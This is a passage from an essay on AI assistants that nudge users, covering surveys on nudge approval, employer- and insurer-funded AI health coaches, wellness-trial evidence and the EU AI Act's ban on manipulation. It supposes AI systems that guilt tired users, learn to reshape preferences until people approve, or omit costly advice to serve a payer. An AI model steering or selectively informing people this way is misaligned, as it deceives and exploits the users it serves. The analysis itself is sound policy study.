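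People preferred open influence for eating, shopping, exercise and investing, but not for productivity at work. But half of those who read about a hidden influence thought it worked mostly on conscious thinking, and Felsen and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. When everyone was included, the difference for eating was no longer statistically significant, while the other three differences still were.

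Participants also said beforehand how much they could use help with such decisions. Those who wanted help liked the programs more, but in four of the five situations, wanting help made no clear difference to how strongly people preferred the open kind. Ruth could want help with her diet and still care how her assistant provides it.

Jung and Mellers (2016), in *American attitudes toward nudges*, surveyed two representative samples of 250 and 800 Americans. They asked "Would you support a policy of...?" and let people answer "Maybe – it depends on the details." Most of the nudges still had more support than opposition, but people liked defaults less than reminders and information, and saw defaults as more of a threat to their autonomy. Both samples opposed making organ donation the default for people getting a driver's license. In the American survey that Reisch and Sunstein cite, by contrast,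 70 percent approved of requiring people to say whether they wanted to donate. Many Americans seem willing to let the government ask whether they want to donate, but not to let it assume that they do.

### Agreeing with the aim but not the method

Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, tried to separate what people think of a nudge's aim from what they think of its method. They asked students in Germany, Israel and the United States to imagine a job with an attractive savings account. Under a new arrangement, 8 percent of their salary would go into the account each month unless they canceled. Some students were told they could choose whether to join, while others were told that the government required employers to enroll everyone but that they could opt out.

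| | Germany | Israel | US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would join by their own choice | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| Of those, dislike the government enrolling people | 59% | 26% | 42% |
| Would stay in if the government enrolled them | 42–55% | 68–70% | 60–65% |

The last row has ranges because two groups answered the questions in different orders. The participants were students making hypothetical choices, and the groups in the second row had only 71 to 126 people each. In a real job, inertia would probably keep many more of them enrolled. Still, many students who wanted the savings plan for themselves disliked having the government enroll them in it, and some would apparently have left a plan they would otherwise have joined.

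In another experiment, the students considered background music that would lead people in workplace cafeterias, without their awareness, to eat less unhealthy food. Hardly anyone disagreed with the aim, but 55 to 67 percent, depending on the country, preferred green labels on healthy food even if the labels worked less well than the music. Those who disliked the music were more worried about manipulation and about what the government might do next. In Israel and the United States, students objected less if employers rather than the government were responsible for the intervention.

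This counts against the idea that Ruth's goal authorizes version B, in which the app silently changes her default. She might willingly set the same default herself and still object to the app doing it. If survey researchers asked her only whether she approved of helping people eat less meat, they would miss her objection.

### How the question changes the answer

People's views also depend on what else they are considering. Sunstein and colleagues describe research by Davidai and Shafir, who found that people preferred informative nudges to nudges such as defaults when judging them side by side, but liked both about equally when judging each kind separately. People also became more willing to accept defaults after learning that these were especially effective. It isn't obvious whether to use the side-by-side or the separate judgments. A comparison gives people more to think about, but it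 may also make them notice a difference they wouldn't otherwise care about.

Approval can also depend on whom a policy's rationale mentions. According to Jung and Mellers, Cornwell and Krantz found that people were more supportive of policies when the rationale was about "people in general" than when it was about "you". Perhaps people think that others are easier to influence than they are, or need more help. Either way, an AI assistant that steers Ruth is steering one particular person, and it is risky to infer from a survey about the public that she wants the same treatment.

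The earlier surveys asked about governments, employers and other companies, not AI assistants. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia, asking them to choose between AI systems that followed different ethical principles. On average, people cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency. A personalized nudge could conflict with all three, because it uses private data, treats people differently and may be hard to notice. But the study wasn't about nudging, and 47 percent of participants belonged to a group with no specific preference except for responsibility. A developer shouldn't take that lack of preference as permission either.

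### What a majority can authorize

Reisch and Sunstein write that public approval can serve as "a kind of permission slip" for officials, but they don't think it should determine policy. People might approve of a nudge because it sounds good and later learn that it doesn't work. Their survey questions didn't state each nudge's costs or benefits, which politicians supported it, or how it had come about.

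Approving of a rule is also different from consenting to be steered. Ruth consents on her own behalf. The 65 percent of British respondents who approved of a green power default were giving an opinion about everyone's electricity, and the other 35 percent hadn't agreed to anything.

Majority support matters when one arrangement has to serve everyone. A utility needs a default contract for customers who don't reply, and choosing the one most people favor is better than letting the company pick the most profitable one. Customers who disagree lose little if they can switch easily, though many of the Swiss customers who wanted a cheaper contract never switched.

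Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, also wants public nudges to be openly debated and independently monitored, with regular checks on how they work in practice. A survey can't replace that process, because someone who ticks "approve" may have thought about the policy for ten seconds and never heard the best objection to it. When an elected government adopts a default, opponents can argue against it, demand evidence and vote for a party that would repeal it. That gives the government some authority over people who disagree, though they still haven't consented.

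None of this carries over to personal steering. Ruth's grocery app can show her lentils and show her neighbor beef, so they don't need a shared arrangement. If the neighbor tells the app to stop suggesting lentils, it should stop, even if 90 percent of the public would like him to eat them. Other citizens can outvote him on the menu of a public canteen, but not on what he wants from his own assistant. They may have good reason to tax beef because it harms others, but they would have to defend that law openly, and it wouldn't entitle a chatbot to keep steering him after he had said no.

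The same applies to Ruth on the evenings when she objects. If she agreed in advance to let the assistant hold her to her plan, the assistant can rely on that agreement within its limits. It can't rely on a poll in which most people said they would like help with self-control.

### Approval before, during and after

Since an assistant can ask Ruth directly, it also matters when it asks. If it asks before any steering begins, the steering can't have influenced her answer, but she may not know what being steered will be like. She might agree to a nightly limit on her feed because it sounds sensible, then find it maddening by the second week.

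During the steering, Ruth knows more and can still stop it. People seem less bothered by defaults when they experience them than when they read about them. Michaelsen reports that in surveys, people generally find open nudges more acceptable. But in experiments where people face a default, telling them about it has often made no difference to how satisfied or free they feel. Perhaps the descriptions make defaults sound more intrusive than they are, or perhaps many participants weren't paying attention, since people often fail to understand such notices. Ruth's approval during the steering would therefore mean more if she could explain what the assistant was doing.

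Approval given afterward is the easiest kind for the steering itself to produce, though it is also the most tempting to rely on because the person has seen the results. Sunstein saw this danger in the case of Jonathan, who approved of the warnings about phoning from the car only after they had changed his mind. Developers make the problem worse if they reward an AI system for approval, because the system could learn to change what people want until they approve.

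Suppose we think at first that the steering is as likely to have harmed Ruth as to have helped her, judged by what she wanted in January. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of people approve afterward when steering has helped them and 30 percent approve when it has harmed them. If Ruth approves, the chance that it helped her rises from 50 to 75 percent:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

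Now suppose the steering changes people's preferences so much that 80 percent approve even when it has harmed them by their earlier standards. Then her approval tells us almost nothing:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

People can also approve of harmful steering without having changed their values. In the experiments with manipulative agents and investment funds, many people were satisfied with chatbots that had misled them, probably because they didn't know they had been misled. This is another reason to distrust approval from people who don't know how they were influenced.

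However, a change of mind can be legitimate. Ruth might try lentils and find that she likes them, or notice that she sleeps better when she puts her phone away. She couldn't have known these things in January, and it would be odd to ignore them because an app had prompted her to try. But this kind of learning is hard to tell apart from a preference that the app has instilled through repetition or guilt.

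Her assistant could test her approval by explaining exactly what it did and asking whether she still approves. Michaelsen describes studies in which people thought less of whoever had set a default when they learned about it afterward, so approval given before the explanation may not last. The assistant could also stop nudging her for a month and then ask again, or compare her answer with what she said in January. It should take a complaint more seriously than praise, because she would be objecting despite any influence it had on her preferences.

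Even if Ruth's approval passes all these checks, it can't give the app permission retroactively. If a neighbor borrows your car without asking and you later say you don't mind, you have forgiven him, but he still took it without permission. Ruth may be glad in June that the app changed her default without telling her. That is a good reason for the app to offer to keep the default, but it doesn't justify changing her savings next without asking.

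## When an employer, insurer or government pays for the steering

In version D, Ruth's employer pays for the chatbot and has chosen eating less meat as its goal, which happens to be one of Ruth's goals too. A commissioner is a third party that pays for or orders steering. Employers and insurers already pay for AI systems that coach people about their health, and governments are starting to use AI to guide people through public services. Many people want to sleep better or exercise more, so a commissioner may be helping them do what they already want. But it is paying to get something it wants for itself, such as lower medical bills.

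### Three programs

*Vitality AI targets rising employer costs with health data* (Randall, 2026) describes an AI coach that Vitality, part of the South African insurance group Discovery, is bringing to American employers. It runs on Google's Gemini models and offers people recommendations, coaching and rewards based on their health and risks. Vitality gets paid, and the employer hopes for lower medical costs. Employees can ignore a recommendation, but Vitality decides which ones they get. According to Vitality (2025), its data cover lifestyle, clinical risk and "propensity for incentives", so the system could learn who responds to rewards. An employer's access to the data depends on its contract and the law.

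An employee who refuses loses any rewards, which can be large. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, by Jones, Molitor and Reif, reports that US law lets employers link as much as 30 percent of the cost of health coverage to a wellness program. For a family plan at the 2026 average premium of $28,303, that would be about $8,500 a year.

Vitality also sells life insurance in Britain with an option called Optimiser. Customers get a discount when they sign up, then earn points for tracked steps and health checks that affect what they pay in later years. The insurer chooses what earns points and sees customers' activity and health check results. It benefits when customers live longer and when they keep their policies. Vitality tells the financial advisers who sell its policies that engaged members are up to 46 percent less likely to cancel. One couple who bought a policy in 2019 would have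 paid about £20 more a month without Optimiser, according to *DRN-5162704*, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision on their complaint.

The US government launched America.gov in September 2026. Beinsure's *Trump launches America.gov AI portal with Google for Medicare enrollment* (2026) describes it as a way for more than 100 million Americans to reach federal services through the AI models Gemini and Grok. A visitor usually arrives with her own goal, such as enrolling in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. But the government pays for much of Medicare, so it has a financial interest in which plan she picks. Her questions could also reveal an illness, so it matters what the agencies and AI companies may keep. She loses little by not using the portal as long as she can still phone someone.

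Officials may also share a goal with companies that would profit from it. CBS News' *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials* reports that administration officials and AI industry insiders used a government-run chat room to launch a campaign to persuade Americans to manage their health care and medical records on apps.

### Why healthier people joining makes programs look good

The best evidence on workplace programs comes from two large American trials, neither of which used AI. For the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study, Jones and colleagues recruited 4,834 university employees and offered a two-year program to 3,300 of them, chosen at random. It included a health screening, an online questionnaire about habits, weekly activities such as classes, and paid time off to take part. Those who completed it earned between $50 and $650.

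In the first year, the program had no significant effect on 40 of the 42 outcomes that Jones and colleagues examined, including medical spending, sick leave and gym visits. More employees reported getting a health screening, and more said that management cared about their health, though that second effect soon disappeared. After two years, the program had made no significant difference to weight, blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar, according to McKnight's Senior Living.

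Many earlier studies had found large savings, and the Illinois data help explain why. In the year before the program began, employees who later joined had cost $1,384 less in medical care than those who didn't. Even if the program had no effect, comparing the two groups could have suggested that it saved that much per person. When Jones and colleagues compared joiners with non-joiners, they found apparent savings like those in the earlier studies, but their comparison of randomly assigned groups ruled out savings that large.

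Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker ran the other trial at BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores. Twenty randomly chosen sites offered activities on nutrition, exercise and stress, with gift cards for taking part. After 18 months, employees at these sites were 8.3 percentage points more likely to say they exercised regularly, and 13.6 points more likely to say they were managing their weight. J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States* reports no measurable effect on the other 27 things employees were asked about, on clinical measures of health, or on medical spending, absence or work performance. After three years, the 25 sites with the program and the 135 without it still showed no significant difference in health, spending or retention, according to MedCity News (2021).

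An employer may not even get fewer sick days. *Effectiveness and Cost-benefit Evaluation of a Comprehensive Workers’ Health Surveillance Program* describes a Dutch trial with 305 meat-processing workers. Workers in the program were absent more and less productive than those outside it, and the program cost the employer money. The trial couldn't fully rule out other causes, so it doesn't show that the program made anyone ill.

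AI coaching might work better than a cooking class, but Vitality's figures don't establish that it does. Randall reports that Vitality's engaged clients had 4 percent lower claims costs, for a return of 180 percent, and that its more active members had 15 percent lower costs after adjusting for risk. Outside firms reviewed these figures, but the data came from Vitality. Clients and members who engage may differ from those who don't, and in Illinois, comparing joiners with non-joiners was still misleading even after extensive adjustment. Vitality also says that one personalized program raised members' daily steps from about 4,900 to 6,900, but that figure covers about 1,500 people and excludes anyone who took part for less than five weeks.

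### Paying people to move

The evidence that insurers can get people to exercise is more encouraging. One Vitality offer uses loss aversion by giving members an Apple Watch at the start and making them repay more of its price in months when they exercise less. RAND's *Assessing the role of incentives in promoting physical activity* used data on 422,643 members in Britain, South Africa and the United States. Members who took the watch had 4.8 more active days a month than members who could only earn rewards, an increase of 34 percent.

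Discovery commissioned the study, and members chose whether to take the watch. Someone who accepts a bet on her own exercise probably already plans to exercise. A new watch may also record walks that her old phone missed. Inactive members with obesity made large gains when they took the offer, but they were much less likely to take it.

*The Vitality Active Rewards with Apple Watch Benefit* (Romanelli, Parkinson and colleagues, 2023) followed British members and found 40 percent more active days with a first watch, and increases of 13 and 11 percent with a second and third. The increase from the first watch seemed to last after the offer ended. *Reduction of Financial Health Incentives and Changes in Physical Activity* (Spilsbury, Wilk and colleagues, 2023) also found only a modest decline in activity among 584,760 people after a program withdrew its payments. So rewards may help start a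 habit that people keep up without them. That would be good news for Ruth, though it wouldn't show that rewards improve health or pay for themselves.

### The commissioner's best case

A life insurer makes money when Ruth stays alive, unlike her social media company, which makes money when she scrolls until midnight. Vitality argues that "when people become healthier, everyone benefits." A life insurer may also keep Ruth as a customer for decades, so it has a reason to care about her health at seventy, which present bias makes it hard for her to do. An employer has a weaker interest because she may change jobs before a healthier diet saves it any money.

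An employer, insurer or government can also reach people who would never look for a coach, and can pay for those who couldn't afford one. In a Vitality-commissioned survey of 2,000 American workers, 53 percent said they had delayed or avoided preventive care because of cost. Benoit (2026), in *AI revolution needed before a crisis in employee health*, argues that employers should use AI to spot possible health problems early, since annual questionnaires and gym memberships often miss them. He adds that employers must put privacy, consent and professional oversight ahead of profits, and that the AI may flag a concern but not diagnose it.

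This case is strongest for things people need to do only occasionally. Vitality reports that the share of eligible members in South Africa who had mammograms rose from 10 to 21 percent in a year after personalized recommendations. There was no control group, but the Illinois program also increased screening. AI is also generally better at getting people to act once than at changing their habits. A reminder about a free mammogram serves a woman who wants one and has put it off, whoever pays for the reminder.

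### A menu that suits the payer

Thrive AI Health, backed by OpenAI's startup fund, built its coach around sleep, food, fitness, stress management and "connection", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI Startup Fund, Arianna Huffington back new AI health coach venture*. Employees want most of these things. But in a 2026 survey in the American Heart Association's *Current Employee Health Trends & Challenges*, nearly half of employees at large companies also wanted better work-life balance. A third of all employees wanted less stress and burnout.

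A coach can teach Ruth a breathing exercise for stress. She might be better off with a second payroll clerk, but her employer is unlikely to pay for a coach that recommends hiring one. She can then choose freely among the coach's suggestions and still end up working on the problems that are cheapest for her employer to solve. Other payers would favor different suggestions. Fortune (2024) reported that Thrive was also talking to pharmaceutical companies about expanding its service, and a drug company might prefer a coach that mentions its drugs.

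### Agreeing when it's hard to refuse

Ruth can delete a grocery app without worrying about her job. If her employer offers her a coach, she may wonder whether her manager would find out if she refused and hold it against her at her next review. She may then agree more because she depends on the job than because she wants the coach, even if her employer never threatens her.

Small payments don't seem to force people to join. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Workplace Wellness Program in Illinois* reports that 47 percent of employees completed the screening without a reward, 59 percent for $100 and 63 percent for $200, so more than a third turned down the $200. But refusing $8,500 would be much harder, because it is a large part of a clerk's income.

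Employees who refuse may also pay for the rewards of those who accept. In Illinois, non-participants were more likely to be in the lowest-paid quarter of staff and had higher medical costs. If an employer funds its rewards by raising everyone's premiums, poorer and sicker employees could be paying for healthier colleagues' bonuses.

Payment can also make people less concerned about privacy, as Kowatsch, Kramer and colleagues (2016) note in *Effects of Charitable Versus Monetary Incentives*, their plan for a trial with a Swiss insurer. They hoped this would help more people join, but payment doesn't make people's data any safer.

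### Penalties presented as rewards

Vitality advertises Optimiser as a way to get rewarded for healthy choices. Customers get up to 40 percent off at the start. After that, Vitality raises the premium by 2.5 percent a year for members at Bronze, the lowest level. The reward for reaching Platinum, the highest level, is that the premium stays the same.

Whether this is a reward or a penalty depends on what you compare it with. Suppose a policy costs £83.33 a month without Optimiser and £50 with the full discount. Leaving aside any other increases, a member who stays at Bronze for 20 years will pay

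£50 × 1.025^20 = £81.93

This is still slightly less than the original full price, so she has had a discount the whole time. But she has also had 20 increases that a more active member would have avoided. Both descriptions are accurate, and the insurer advertises the more attractive one, the discount. It also sets the full price, so it could raise that price to make the discount look larger.

Customers can find these rules hard to understand. Under the version sold to the couple in the ombudsman's case, even a Platinum member's premium would rise by 1 percent if they skipped the yearly health check. The couple said nobody had made clear that they would have to pay for the checks, which cost £10 each and later £12.50. Vitality accepted that its salesperson should have told them, and it offered them £150. The ombudsman thought this was fair because the couple would probably have bought the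 policy anyway. In another case, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6305023*, an agent wrongly told a customer that her status didn't affect her premium. She stopped taking part and missed out on possible discounts.

### When the data outlive the discount

An insurer that starts with discounts can add penalties later. UnitedHealthcare, the largest American health insurer, offers members up to $1,000 a year for healthy behavior they prove with activity trackers. Axios' *UnitedHealthcare incentivizes healthy patient behavior* (2023) reports that watchdogs feared it could eventually penalize unhealthy lifestyles. Budhraja (2026), writing on a health-data company's website, says the car insurer Progressive gave only discounts for tracked driving for four years before adding surcharges. That's one company in another industry, but it shows why a promise about this year's prices may not be enough.

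Employers could also misuse health data to get rid of expensive employees. Jones and colleagues calculated that a university's savings would cover the whole cost of its wellness program if it increased by 4.3 percentage points the share of employees who, like those who joined the program, had low medical spending. An employer could therefore profit from a program that made nobody healthier, if healthy people were more likely to stay. But they found no effect on who stayed over 30 months. An AI coach would add to the risk, because people may tell it things a yearly questionnaire would miss, such as insomnia, drinking or plans to have a baby.

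### Better sleep or fewer sick days

Suppose Leo works rotating shifts in a warehouse at Ruth's company and tells the employer's AI coach that he wants to sleep better. The company pays for the coach because it wants fewer sick days, which cost it $300 each. The table compares four pieces of advice, using invented numbers.

| Advice to Leo | Extra sleep per night | Change in sick days per year | Other yearly cost to the company | Company's net gain |
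| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep your phone out of the bedroom | 15 minutes | −0.5 | $0 | $150 |
| Ask to stop working nights | 60 minutes | −2 | $3,000 | −$2,400 |
| Stay home after a very bad night | 5 minutes | +3 | $0 | −$900 |
| Come to work unless you have a fever | None | −1 | $0 | $300 |

A coach that suggested only that Leo keep his phone out of the bedroom would help both him and the company. But the best advice for Leo is to ask to stop working nights, a change that would cost the company far more than it saved. The advice that saves the company the most doesn't help him sleep at all.

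If the company rewarded the coach only for reducing sick days, the coach would also tell Leo to stop working nights. The company would probably notice the cost and remove that option, and the coach would then get the best score by telling tired people to come to work. Without lying to Leo, it could give him good advice about his phone and never mention his shifts.

A health insurer might give him better advice, because it would save money if he slept more and wouldn't have to pay anyone else to cover his nights. But if the insurer wanted to keep his employer as a client, it might leave out the night shifts too. Employers can also change the work itself. *Cost–Benefit Evaluation of an Organizational-Level Intervention Program for Decreasing Sickness Absence* (Severin, Svensson and Akerstrom, 2022) studied a Swedish program that gave public-sector workplaces money, and in some cases a facilitator,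 to do that.

### Four safeguards

Four safeguards would each deal with a different part of Leo's problem. A duty of loyalty would require whoever runs the coach to put the user's interests ahead of the payer's, as lawyers already do when someone else pays the client's bill. A data wall would keep the payer from seeing what individual users do or say. An independent audit would check how the system behaves, and a right to refuse without penalty would ensure that nobody loses money or standing by staying out.

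| Safeguard | Advice that favors the company | Pressure to join | Use of his data against him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty of loyalty | Forbids it | Little effect | Forbids it |
| Data wall | No effect | Reduces it if the wall also hides who joined | Prevents most of it |
| Independent audit | Can detect it | Little effect | Can detect it |
| Right to refuse without cost | No effect on those who join | Removes most of it | Protects those who refuse |

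The duty of loyalty matters most, because it is the only one of the four that would require the coach to mention the night shifts. Leo can't be expected to notice if the coach leaves them out, especially since people in the fund experiment were almost as satisfied with bad advice as with good. Some employers probably won't pay for a coach that tells their staff to ask for expensive changes. But if employers' and employees' interests are as closely aligned as the commissioner's case assumes, loyalty should rarely cost employers much.

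Leo would also need a way to check that the company was keeping its promise. An auditor could ask the coach the same questions with and without the company's instructions and compare the answers. The firms that reviewed Vitality's figures looked at costs, which matter to a buyer, but an employee would want to know whether the advice was the best available for him. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the records auditors need may contain intimate information, so an audit can weaken a data wall. They suggest storing records in layers, so that each reviewer sees only what she needs.

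A data wall is easier to check than loyalty, but it often depends on a company's promise. Google says of the data in its health coach, "It's all for you, not for ads." That promise covers advertising, but Google also markets the coach to employers and health plans, according to *Introducing the new personal health coach powered by Gemini*. Even if a company reports only averages to an employer, the average for an office of four people can reveal information about one of them.

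A right to refuse without losing anything would rule out most rewards for joining, and rewards do get more people to join. An employer could instead give everyone paid time for a screening and never ask who used it for one. Almost half of the Illinois employees who were offered no reward still completed the screening. Losing some participants seems reasonable if it means knowing that the rest wanted to be there, at least until someone shows that these programs improve health.

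### Advertisers as a fourth kind of payer

Ruth may use a free assistant that makes money from advertisements, with no employer, insurer or government paying for it. Perplexity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all put advertisements in AI products by January 2026, when OpenAI said it would soon test them in the free version of ChatGPT, according to the Schneier on Security essay *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* The essay asks how someone planning a vacation could tell whether an assistant recommended a hotel because it suited her or because the hotel had paid.

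Advertisers have less reason than the other payers to care how things turn out for Ruth. A life insurer loses money if she dies young, and an employer loses a day's work if she's ill. But if she asks how to sleep better and the assistant recommends a $2,000 mattress, the seller keeps the money even if she sleeps no better, unless she returns the mattress. Ruth can also guess the interests of the one employer paying for a coach, whereas an ad-funded assistant might have a different payer for every question.

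The essay recommends requiring companies to disclose paid endorsements, banning advertisements for dangerous products, and having governments build public AI models. Disclosure would help Ruth notice the mattress company's influence, but the bookstore experiment suggests it wouldn't protect her much. A duty of loyalty would protect her more, because the assistant would have to tell her first that putting her phone away at eleven costs nothing.

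## Where law and AI developers' rules draw the line

A coach with a duty of loyalty would have to mention Leo's night shifts, but the European Union's ban on manipulative AI imposes no such duty and applies only when manipulation is likely to cause significant harm. A system that steers people toward something good for them will therefore usually fall outside the ban, regardless of who is paying or whether those people agreed to be steered.

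### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans harmful manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans harmful exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

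The European Commission explains how it reads these bans in *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. It wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high. The guidelines aren't binding, as the Commission noted in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the bans mean.

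The first draft of the ban covered only "subliminal techniques". In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (2023), Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues warned that this would achieve little if it meant only images or sounds that people don't consciously notice, because these have weak, very brief effects and seem to trigger an action only if the person already intends it. The narrow reading would also have missed the messages Uber sent to drivers who were about to stop work, such as "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings", which made stopping feel like a loss. The researchers proposed a broader reading of the term. The final text instead added manipulative and deceptive techniques, following amendments by the European Parliament, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

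Article 5(1)(a) now applies only if an AI system meets four conditions.

The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission says a system could learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because its training rewards them. A technique can count if it exploits a bias or a situation that makes people easier to influence. The Commission thinks manipulation is usually hidden but doesn't require that, so a technique can count even if people notice it but can't resist it. This approach is closest to the view that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning.

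The technique must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. To make one, she needs to understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the system might affect her behavior. To judge impairment, authorities would normally consider an average member of the group the system targets, but they can consider a particular individual if the manipulation is personalized, which matters for hypernudges.

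Third, the person must make a choice she wouldn't otherwise have made. Authorities only have to prove that this is likely to happen, not that it already has.

Finally, the choice must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count.

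Article 5(1)(b) omits the condition about informed decisions, because the people it protects may already find such decisions harder. But their vulnerability has to come from one of the three listed sources. The Commission says loneliness doesn't qualify, since anyone can be lonely. By the same reasoning, Ruth's tiredness at eleven at night wouldn't qualify either.

### Why good goals usually escape the ban

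One of the Commission's examples shows how much the ban depends on harm. A chatbot meant to help people live healthily exploits their weaknesses and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water. If this could foreseeably give someone a heart attack, and the provider hasn't taken proper precautions, the ban applies even though the provider meant well.

In the second, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission says the ban doesn't apply, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. It adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits.

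The Commission doesn't say whether the users in its smoking example wanted to quit. Its reasoning would protect the chatbot even if they had never stated that goal, as long as quitting is good for them. This is more paternalistic than Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" criterion.

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which gives people accurate information, explains what the system is for and leaves them able to judge for themselves. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Consent can also make some techniques acceptable. The Commission accepts subliminal techniques for teaching a foreign language if the system discloses them and the user freely agrees. The AI Act also allows such techniques in medical treatment, provided that the patient or a legal representative explicitly consents.

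If Ruth understands and authorizes a method, it probably isn't manipulative in the Commission's sense. If she has stated only a goal, the method might be manipulative, but helping her reach the goal will rarely do her significant harm. The ban doesn't apply if either manipulation or significant harm is absent. A stated goal isn't a complete defense, though, because the people the exercise chatbot endangered presumably wanted to be healthy too.

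### The ban applied to Ruth's chatbots

| Condition | C: The chatbot uses guilt at 11 p.m. | D: The employer's chatbot writes by day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulative technique | Probably, because it exploits her tiredness and hides the reason for its timing | Probably not, if it is honest about its aim and who pays |
| Impaired decision | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Choice not otherwise made | Yes, if the message works | Yes, if the message works |
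| Significant harm | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

In one example, the Commission calls an advertising system manipulative if it secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. This supports the first verdict on version C. Ruth's chatbot chooses its moment in a similar way, but she ends up with lentils instead of a higher-priced product. The ban might apply if the chatbot pressed someone with an eating disorder to cut out more and more foods.

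In version D, it makes little difference that the employer pays. The Commission says manipulators often benefit at the other person's expense, but this isn't one of the four conditions. An employer would run a greater risk if its coach manipulated exhausted warehouse workers into coming to work, since one of them might crash a forklift. Article 5 also separately bans inferring emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so an employer's coach generally couldn't study Ruth's face or voice to find out when she felt weak.

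Financial steering can reach the threshold for significant harm more easily than advice about dinner. Suppose Ruth saves $400 a month for 30 years. After fees, a fund that grows by 5 percent a year would leave her with about $333,000, and one that grows by 4 percent about $278,000. If a chatbot manipulated her into the second fund in a single conversation, it would cost her about $55,000. That would probably count as significant harm, but an authority would still have to show that the chatbot did more than recommend the fund persuasively.

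The ban has applied since February 2025 but doesn't seem to have led to a public fine so far. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act. The amendments added two prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Enforcement is difficult partly because only the user and the company can see a chatbot's conversations. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that outside researchers can collect public posts to study a social media algorithm, but may have to ask users to donate their chats to study a chatbot. He also criticizes the AI Act for relying mainly on companies' own assessments. A company that tests its own chatbot can decide what counts as harmful behavior, and it has little reason to look for a pattern like the one in version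 C.

### Which messages a patient's chatbot may send

Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, tried to turn the law into advice for designers. They considered a chatbot for stroke survivors who have left the hospital, which answers their questions, monitors their recovery, and reminds them to exercise and take their medication. Two researchers in human–computer interaction drafted the analysis, and four legal scholars reviewed it over three rounds until everyone agreed. The paper sets out six principles for the reminders, each with an example of an acceptable nudge and a manipulative message.

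| Principle | Nudge | Manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respect autonomy | Asks whether the patient wants to do hand exercises now or later | Warns that recovery will fail unless the patient starts now |
| Be transparent | Explains that the exercises are part of the rehabilitation plan | Tells the patient to exercise without explaining why |
| Be truthful | Says that a questionnaire will help track recovery | Makes up a figure for how many similar patients never skip exercises |
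| Keep claims in proportion | Says that medication supports recovery | Promises that medication will prevent another stroke |
| Consider vulnerabilities | Offers a tired patient a shorter session | Says that skipping exercises fails the family |
| Fit the user's goals | Mentions the patient's own goal of walking daily | Orders the patient to walk 10,000 steps a day |

Marsfeldt and colleagues present the second kind of message as grounds for exclusion under the AI Act. But the table doesn't apply the significant-harm condition, and most of these messages probably wouldn't meet it on their own. Telling someone to exercise without giving a reason is brusque but hardly manipulative. The promise about medication is much more dangerous, because a patient who believes it might not call an ambulance when a second stroke begins. Many stroke survivors also have lasting disabilities, so Article 5(1)(b)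 may protect them.

The table is a better guide to good practice than to what the ban covers. By its standards, the chatbot in version C fits Ruth's goal but fails to consider her vulnerabilities, since it uses guilt when she is tired. Meeting one principle doesn't make up for failing another, so the fact that the goal is hers wouldn't excuse the method.

A chatbot that falls outside the manipulation ban may still have to meet the EU's rules on medical devices. Marsfeldt and colleagues say that advice to take a daily walk is ordinary wellness advice when it comes from a chatbot for the general public. If the chatbot is meant for stroke survivors and presents the walk as a way to recover movement, the same advice may count as treatment. The developer might then need clinical evidence and an outside review. The device rules seem a better check on helpful steering than the manipulation ban,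 because regulators can ask whether the advice works and is safe before anyone is harmed.

The AI Act also doesn't cover the simplest chatbots. Marsfeldt and colleagues note that a chatbot doesn't count as AI under the Act if it follows only fixed if-then rules, with no learning or language processing. The Act therefore wouldn't apply to a script that sent everyone a guilt-inducing message at eleven, though other laws could still apply.

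### European rules that don't require significant harm

Consumer law covers more of the everyday steering. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The European Commission notes that the directive doesn't require significant harm, and that even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

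The silent default in version B is therefore more likely to break consumer law than the AI Act. Ruth might buy different groceries because the app let her think that nothing had changed. The directive is less useful in version D, because her employer isn't selling her anything. The AI Act also protects people outside commercial settings, but only from significant harm, so neither law may cover the employer's chatbot.

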